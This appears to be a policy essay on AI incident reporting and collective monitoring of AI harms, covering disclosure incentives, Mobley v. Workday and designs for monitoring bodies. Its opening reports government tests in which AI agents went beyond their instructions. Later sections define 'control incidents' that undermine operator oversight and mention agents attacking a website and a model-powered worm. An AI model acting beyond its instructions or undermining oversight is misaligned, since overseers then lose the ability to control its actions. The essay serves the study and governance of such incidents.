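Government testers can observe a model before or after release and count the tests in which nothing went wrong. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that agents had gone beyond their instructions in 10 of 122 test runs, or about 8 per cent. It counted 19 separate actions, 17 of them by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, but most came from one agent's sustained activity. News reports of rogue agents do not include the total number of runs, so readers cannot calculate a rate from them. AISI's 8 per cent applies only to these tests and does not show how often agents misbehave in ordinary work.

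With several sources, researchers could estimate how many incidents all of them have missed. Suppose that developers disclose 20 incidents and outsiders independently find 15, of which five are on both lists. The outsiders have found a quarter of the developers' incidents. If they found the same share of all incidents, the total is

15 ÷ ¼ = 60.

The two lists contain 30 different incidents, so another 30 would remain unknown. Biologists estimate animal populations in a similar way. The method assumes that one source does not affect the other, which is often false here. If a developer discloses an incident because outsiders have already found it, the lists overlap more and the estimate is too low. Both sources may also miss the same quiet failures inside a company's network.

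### The federal reporting process

On 9 October 2026, after Anthropic's disclosure, the White House's new Super Intelligence Force said that AI companies must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and repair any harm. It called this "not optional" but named no penalty for companies that failed to disclose incidents. At its first formal meeting a few days later, the task force asked Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, to design a reporting process.

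The next day, three federal agencies published voluntary guidance on incidents during training and testing. It covers "control incidents", in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and that compromise its operator's limits or oversight, even if no outsider is affected. It also covers near misses, which could foreseeably have become control incidents. The agencies ask developers to keep tamper-resistant logs, reconstruct what the agents did and strengthen their controls before restarting a system.

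The definition is much wider than California's. Hoefer thinks it fits the visa applications, and it would clearly fit the Hugging Face breach. It excludes cases caused mainly by an outsider tricking the model. But the guidance is voluntary, so companies can ignore it, and it gives the public no right to see the reports.

### Whether wider duties would discourage candour

Hoefer warns that the most useful reports are also the most dangerous for the company that writes them. A good report describes what failed, what engineers knew and when they knew it. Other developers could learn from these details, but a prosecutor or somebody suing the company could use them against it. OpenAI's experience supports this concern, since regulators in California and the EU opened investigations after it disclosed the Hugging Face breach. But Fischer and Presta note that the main American hacking law requires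 proof of intent, which is hard to show when an AI system acts by itself.

Whether a company gains by keeping quiet depends on the chance that somebody else will reveal the incident. Let D be the cost of disclosing it, including lawsuits and bad publicity. Let P be the extra penalty for hiding it, and q the chance that it comes out anyway. A company that cares only about money will disclose if

D < q × (D + P).

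Suppose disclosing an incident costs a company $10 million. If there is no extra penalty for hiding it, silence is cheaper unless discovery is certain. With an extra penalty of $10 million, disclosure is cheaper if the chance of discovery is above 50 per cent. With a penalty of $40 million, that threshold falls to 20 per cent.

A safe harbour, which limits the legal consequences for companies that report promptly, also gives them more reason to disclose. If it reduced the cost of disclosing to $2 million and the penalty for hiding stayed at $10 million, the company should disclose whenever the chance of discovery was above 10 per cent ($2 million divided by $20 million). Wider duties therefore need not reduce candour if they come with real penalties for silence and some protection for honest reports. The White House's initial duty had neither. In November, the task force urged agencies to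 limit regulatory liability for companies that report critical incidents, according to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*.

A company can avoid reporting an incident by never looking for it. Arnold and Llerena warn that if a risk assessment can trigger a duty to report, but the law sets no minimum standard for the assessment, companies have a reason to assess risks badly or not at all. They favour brief reports on a wide range of incidents and detailed ones only on the most serious, and would let companies combine and anonymise some reports.

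GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from September 2026, addresses several of these weaknesses. It proposes extending mandatory reporting to near misses and to incidents during training, testing and internal use, which would cover both the Hugging Face breach and the visa applications. Developers would have to preserve specified data, so they could not escape scrutiny by deleting their logs. Serious incidents would require an independent investigation, and if the law set the investigation's scope, a developer could not exclude questions about its own safeguards. GovAI also wants better ways to identify whose agent took an action, trials of safe harbours, and checks that developers carry out their plans to fix failures.

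These reforms focus on the developers of the most powerful models. In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, a memo from Cornell's Citizens and Technology Lab, Matias and Zhang (2026) argue that New York's law will miss many dangerous systems because it identifies them by the money and computing power used in training. They would also consider how independently a system acts, what tools it can use and where people use it. They cite a June 2026 University of Toronto experiment showing that publicly available models running on local computers could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads.

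The developer of an open-weight model usually can't see what happens after people download it, so Matias and Zhang want reporting to cover the whole chain of organisations that deploy a system. They also say New York's law gives some organisations a reason to avoid reporting, and they propose making reports cheaper to file and setting strict conflict-of-interest rules. Extending the reporting duty along the chain could cover companies like Trajectory Labs, an evaluator rather than a frontier developer, which ran the agents that attacked Epoch's website.

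## What a collective monitor for AI would need

Performing rights societies can police bars because they meet nearly all of the conditions in the first column below. AI harms meet only some of them:

| Condition | Songs played in bars | Songs copied by AI developers | Hidden pricing | Psychological harm from chatbots | Hiring bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A legal right plainly infringed | Yes | Disputed between courts | Usually not | Sometimes, but the cause is hard to prove | Yes, if a tool unfairly disadvantages a protected group |
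| An event an outsider can recognise | Yes | Only if the model memorised the song | Yes, if shoppers compare prices at the same time | Seldom a single event | No, only a pattern across many applicants |
| Access to usage records | Poor for bars, good for broadcasters | Only the developer has them | Shoppers have their own screens | Users have their own chats | Employers and software companies have them |
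| A remedy worth more than the cost of proof | Yes | Yes, where courts find infringement | Rarely | Only in severe cases | Only for a large group |
| Income that pays for monitoring | Licence fees | Fees from other users of music | None | None | None unless the group wins or settles |
| A mandate from those represented | Membership contracts | Contracts, sometimes with extra agreements | Volunteers only | People who donate chats or sue | People who opt in, or a class that a court approves |

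Copyright comes closest to having a collective monitor for AI, because GEMA already had members and an income when it sued OpenAI and Suno. But GEMA lacks access to the developers' records.

Shoppers usually have no legal right to challenge hidden pricing, because American shops may generally charge customers different prices. Instacart still ended its price tests after bad publicity, so a legal right matters less when a company depends on the goodwill of the people it affects. A company that sells hiring software depends on employers, and the job applicants it ranks cannot take their business elsewhere.

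People harmed by a chatbot often have better records of their conversations than songwriters have of performances of their songs, because they can save every message. But proving that the chatbot caused a breakdown may require medical evidence about each person, which is expensive to gather and hard to pool.

Income is the hardest condition to meet. A performing rights society can charge bars a fee every year because songwriters want the bars to keep playing their songs. A monitor for hiring bias couldn't fund itself this way, because rejected applicants want the bias to stop, and nobody should sell an employer a licence to discriminate. A successful lawsuit brings in money only once, and the better the remedy works, the less there is to collect afterwards. A monitor for most AI harms would therefore need dues, grants, taxes or a levy.

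### *Mobley v. Workday*

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, says he sent over 100 applications to employers that use AI hiring tools from the software company Workday, and that none succeeded. Some rejections came within hours. He sued Workday in February 2023, according to *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (Columbus' BIN 1230, 2026).

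Mobley's own record proves little. In 2024, employers received more than 356 million applications through Workday and made more than 27 million offers, or about one offer for every 13 applications. If every application had the same independent chance of success, about 38 of every 100,000 people who sent 100 applications each would be rejected every time by luck alone. The true number would be higher, because some people apply for jobs that don't suit them.

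In May 2025, Judge Rita Lin let Mobley invite other applicants aged 40 and over to join his age discrimination claim. The claim relies on "disparate impact", which means that a practice can be unlawful because of its effect on a group, even if nobody intended that effect. The plaintiffs have to show a significant disparity, identify the practice responsible and prove that it caused the disparity. Lin explained in the *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) that thousands of people could do this together because the same evidence could show whether Workday's system put older applicants at a disadvantage, however different their qualifications.

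Workday objected that the group might include hundreds of millions of people. Lin replied that if so, it was because Mobley had plausibly accused the company of discriminating against a very large number of applicants.

American courts usually decide in two stages whether such a group can stay together. In the first stage, the plaintiffs' account only has to be plausible, and if they win, the only result is that other people receive notice of the case. After both sides have gathered evidence, the defendant can ask the court to break up the group, and the judge examines the facts more strictly. A low initial standard suits diffuse harms because people have to hear about a case before they can contribute to it.

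The court also dealt with the problem that applicants don't know which employers used AI. In July 2025 it ordered Workday to list the customers that had switched on AI features from HiredScore, a company Workday had acquired, as HR Dive reported. The list went to an independent administrator. An applicant could send in a form knowing only that she was over 40 when she applied for jobs through Workday, and the administrator then checked whether the employers had used the AI features. If she joined, those employers would learn her name, which may have deterred people who were still looking for work.

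More than 15,000 people joined the lawsuit against Workday, but they have struggled to get the data that would prove their case. On 29 May 2026, a magistrate judge refused to make Workday hand over the results of its own bias tests. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing And Applicant Data* that the tests were confidential because Workday's lawyers had selected the test data and used the results to give legal advice. The judge also ruled that Workday did not control its customers' data on applicants. But she ordered Workday to produce official reports about its own workforce, because it uses the same tools for its own hiring.

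The ruling on applicant data was based on Workday's contracts, under which each customer owns its data. CDF Labor Law's *AI Hiring Litigation* (2026) points out that plaintiffs can still subpoena the employers. Some employers that received subpoenas told the plaintiffs to ask Workday. The plaintiffs' declarations cover 112 employers that had switched on one of the disputed features. If it cost $10,000 to get the data from each, the total would be $1.12 million. No rejected applicant would spend that alone, but split among 15,000 people it comes to about $75 each.

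A group also has to trust whoever represents it. In January 2026, Lin wrote in *Order Requiring Plaintiffs' Counsel to File Reply Explaining Their Delay* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) that the evidence strongly suggested the plaintiffs' lawyers had been "asleep at the wheel" for seven months. The lawyers had received a list of Workday's customers in October but had not subpoenaed any of them. Lin learned much of this from Workday, which had an interest in exposing its opponents' mistakes. The thousands of people whose claims were at stake had little chance of noticing the delay themselves.

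In March 2026, Lin rejected Workday's argument that job applicants cannot bring disparate-impact claims under the federal age discrimination law, according to HR Dive. In July the court refused to let Workday appeal early, Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* reports. The plaintiffs asked in September to bring class actions over race, sex, age and disability. A class action for damages normally includes everyone who fits the class definition unless they opt out, so one could cover far more people than the 15,000 who joined the age claim.

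On 10 November, Workday opposed that request and asked Lin to break up the existing group. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises its arguments. Workday says there is no evidence that its AI scored most of the people who joined, and that employers made the decisions. The plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because it was missing from the data they had obtained. Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

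Workday also argues that the plaintiffs received the same rejections or silence from the 112 employers that used the features as from nearly 500 that did not. This is weak evidence, because people who join a lawsuit about rejection have mostly been rejected everywhere. A better test would compare older and younger applicants at both kinds of employer. Suppose employers using the features interviewed 10 per cent of younger applicants and 6 per cent of older ones, while the other employers interviewed 10 and 9 per cent. The gap would be three percentage points wider at employers using the features. The comparison would be imperfect, because employers that buy such tools may differ in other ways. It would also require applicants' ages, which the plaintiffs do not have.

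### Representative actions in the European Union

Under EU Directive 2020/1828, which has applied since June 2023, each member state approves "qualified entities", such as consumer associations, that can sue on consumers' behalf, so an injured person does not have to start the claim. An organisation that wants to sue in another member state must be an independent non-profit with at least a year of public work protecting consumers, and must disclose where its money comes from.

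A qualified entity can ask a court to stop an unlawful practice without naming a victim, proving that anyone lost money, or showing that the company was at fault. That removes two of the obstacles Mobley faced. Each country decides whether consumers must opt in to a claim for compensation or are included unless they opt out, but people who live outside the country where the case is brought must always opt in. Once the entity has presented the evidence it can reasonably get, the court can order the company or a third party to disclose more evidence.

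The directive covers only breaches of listed laws, which include the EU's rules on data protection, unfair commercial practices and AI. An association could use it against a shop that unlawfully hid its pricing methods. It would be much less useful to rejected job applicants, because it protects consumers and does not list the EU's employment discrimination laws.

It also does little to fund monitoring. The losing side normally pays the winner's legal costs, and there is no equivalent of American statutory damages to make small claims profitable. Outside investors may finance a case if national law allows, but they may not steer it against consumers' interests or fund a case against a competitor. These rules reduce the risk of capture but probably also deter some investors.

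### Collective data rights

A group can sue only if somebody has broken a law. *Developing a Framework for Collective Data Rights* (Tennison, 2024) argues that data protection law leaves out many people affected by algorithms, because it gives rights to the individuals the data describe. When a navigation app sends traffic down a quiet street, it uses data about drivers and congestion. The residents get the noise and pollution but have no data rights to exercise.

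Tennison's campaign group, Connected by Data, commissioned a law firm to examine how British law applies in three such situations. In one, police used old crime records to decide where to patrol, which increased searches in neighbourhoods they already over-policed. The other two involved a train company's surge pricing and a social media company that removed legitimate posts about LGBTQ+ subjects or in languages other than English. The firm found gaps in people's power to influence a system before it is used, to get an independent review or compensation afterwards, and to learn enough about the system to do either.

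Tennison proposes three changes that governments could start on immediately. Organisations would assess a system's effects on communities and consult those communities, including people whose data the system does not use. Groups could seek redress for harms too small to qualify when courts consider each person separately. Organisations would also have to disclose more about their systems, especially the systems' collective effects. A wider right of access to relevant data, which Tennison also discusses, could have given the Workday applicants the ages and scores they needed without hundreds of subpoenas.

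Deciding who speaks for a community is difficult. Residents may want a navigation app to keep traffic off their street, while drivers and local shops want it to keep sending traffic there. Tennison acknowledges the concern that collective rights could weaken individual ones. The risk is greatest if a group can consent on behalf of its members. It is much smaller if the group can only demand information or a review, because a member who disagrees gives up nothing. Legislators could therefore begin with rights to information and redress.

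### A membership body that runs tests

A consumer association, trade union or patients' group could recruit people who use AI systems or face decisions made with them, test those systems and support members' claims. Its data would come from members' screens, job applications and chat logs, and it could also study public posts. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* describes an analysis of a Reddit forum about ChatGPT that found posts about using ChatGPT for therapy, companionship or emotional support grew substantially after GPT-4o's release in May 2024. A monitor could have spotted this change almost as it happened, though it could not have known how many users were involved.

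The body would have to go to court to compel a company to do anything. Its tests could also be risky, because developers' terms of service often prohibit safety research and allow developers to ban the researchers. Bommasani and colleagues note that more than 350 AI researchers and advocates signed a letter in March 2024 asking for a safe harbour to protect people who test systems in the public interest.

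Members' dues could fund the monitor. A budget of $2 million would need 200,000 people paying $10 a year, and most would be tempted to let others pay, because people who don't pay would also benefit when a shop stops hidden price tests. An established organisation can avoid this problem by making AI monitoring a small addition to a membership people already want. People join Consumer Reports for its product reviews, for example, and unions for help at work.

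Grants would fill the gap more quickly but could influence what the body tests. A foundation linked to an AI company might discourage research on its products, and an investor in a lawsuit might prefer a large settlement to getting the problem fixed. The body could refuse money from companies it tests, publish its other sources of income and let members vote on whether to accept a settlement. This design suits hidden pricing best, because members can see the evidence themselves. For hiring bias, the body could find applicants and pay for subpoenas, but it would still need a court to obtain the employers' data.

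### A statutory body that developers pay for

A legislature could instead create a body that receives usage data from all large developers and charges them for its work, much as streaming services report to the Mechanical Licensing Collective and fund it. Users would not have to join, because the law would cover all of them. It could also reserve board seats for users' organisations, independent researchers and people with experience of the harms.

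For psychological harm, each developer could take a random sample of conversations every month, apply shared definitions, and report the number of users and the rate of each harm. That would supply the exposure figures that outsiders lack. To protect privacy, developers could keep the conversations and send only totals, and the monitoring body could withhold any category with very few people.

The body would then need a way to check the totals. Suppose its staff secretly held 1,000 test conversations that clearly met the definition of harm, and the developer's software detected 600 of them. If the software missed real cases equally often, a report of 3,000 cases would imply about 5,000 actual cases. The staff could also hold harmless conversations to measure false alarms. The developer might learn to recognise test accounts, so the body would have to keep changing them and inspect some real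 conversations with users' permission.

A levy could be small for each user. If the developers had 500 million users between them, a body costing $50 million a year would need 10 cents per user annually. The greater problem is capture. Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024), in *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*, warn that industry-funded monitoring can be poor without the right incentives. If developers could negotiate the levy each year, they could threaten to cut it after an embarrassing finding. The law should fix a formula for several years and let the body choose its own auditors. Users' representatives need oversight too, since insiders at SGAE allegedly exploited the society's payment rules for their own gain.

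The Mechanical Licensing Collective can end the licence of a streaming service that does not report. An AI developer has no comparable licence to lose, so the legislature would have to give a collective monitor power to demand data and impose fines. Even then, the monitor would miss people who run open-weight models on their own computers. It would also detect little hiring bias if it collected data only from developers, because employers, not developers, know who was interviewed.

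### A public agency that joins existing sources

Stein and colleagues propose "interconnected post-deployment monitoring", in which governments link information that different organisations already have and use the results to choose remedies. Cloud companies that run AI models know how much each industry uses them. Companies that build applications know what people use them for, such as screening CVs or seeking therapy. Incident reports, surveys and economic statistics show what happens to people afterwards.

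The agency would have no members, and taxpayers would fund it. It could start by asking companies for a few figures, such as the number of users and the volume of use in each sector and region. Britain's Office for National Statistics already receives combined data from payment companies and, under the Digital Economy Act 2017, can require businesses to answer surveys. Voluntary requests are quicker and more flexible, but the most cooperative companies may not be typical. A legal duty to answer would fill the gaps if officials knew enough to ask for the right data.

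For hiring bias, usage data might show that many employers relied on the same few AI systems. If one was biased, hundreds of employers could reject the same older applicant for the same reason. The agency could then compare older people's employment before and after each industry adopted the system. Industries change for many reasons at once, so the comparison would more often help investigators decide where to look than establish cause and effect. Stein and colleagues are optimistic, though, that joining sources in this way can establish it.

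Searching so much data would produce false alarms. Suppose the agency checks 1,000 possible harms, of which 20 are real, with a test that detects 80 per cent of real harms and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the others. It will flag 16 real harms and 49 false ones. If it repeats the test on fresh, independent data, about 13 real harms and two or three false ones will remain. The over-representation test could be the first check, but the agency should not accuse a company until a harm has passed the second. As with the courts' two stages for group claims, the agency would need less evidence to start an inquiry than to act on it.

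Companies may object that the figures would reveal profitable markets to competitors. Stein and colleagues reply that some publicity could encourage useful competition, and that governments have sometimes created conflicts between commerce and public safety by promising companies in other industries complete confidentiality. The agency could publish totals for each industry and keep each company's figures private unless they pointed to a serious harm.

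A new agency could also duplicate the work of existing regulators. Bommasani and colleagues think those regulators may already have the authority to deal with many of the problems that reports uncover, and recommend consolidating reporting so that people do not have to report the same event several times. An agency that collected data once and passed the results to the responsible regulator would add less bureaucracy than one that also investigated and punished companies.

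Some overlap is useful, though, because a government can lose interest in a type of harm. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces American laws against job discrimination, supported Mobley early in his case. In April 2025, President Trump directed it and the Justice Department to stop using disparate impact in enforcement, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*. Mobley's lawsuit continued because private plaintiffs could still sue. If a single agency had been the only body with access to the data, it could have ended such an inquiry by not investigating.

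### Pooling evidence without pooling prices

The Supreme Court suggested in *BMI v. CBS* that the antitrust danger in ASCAP came from selling licences jointly rather than from pooling the search for infringers. Shoppers who compare what their screens show and applicants who compare rejections are not competing sellers, so pooling their evidence cannot raise a price.

Pooling evidence is harder to keep separate from pooling prices when the people involved are also competing sellers. Rideshare drivers who share their pay data can find out whether an algorithm underpays them. If they then agree to refuse any ride below a certain fare, they could face a price-fixing claim in the United States, where the law often treats them as independent businesses. A blanket AI licence for songs or books also pools prices, and would need the same safeguards as ASCAP's. To avoid these problems, a monitor could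 publish evidence and support claims but let its members set their own terms.

A monopoly over evidence creates a different danger, because nobody else could discover the monitor's mistakes. But having every researcher collect the same data would be wasteful. If collection costs $20 million and each analysis costs $1 million, five groups would spend $105 million working separately but $25 million sharing one collection. One body could collect the data, and the law could require it to let several independent groups analyse the data under the same privacy rules and publish their findings freely.
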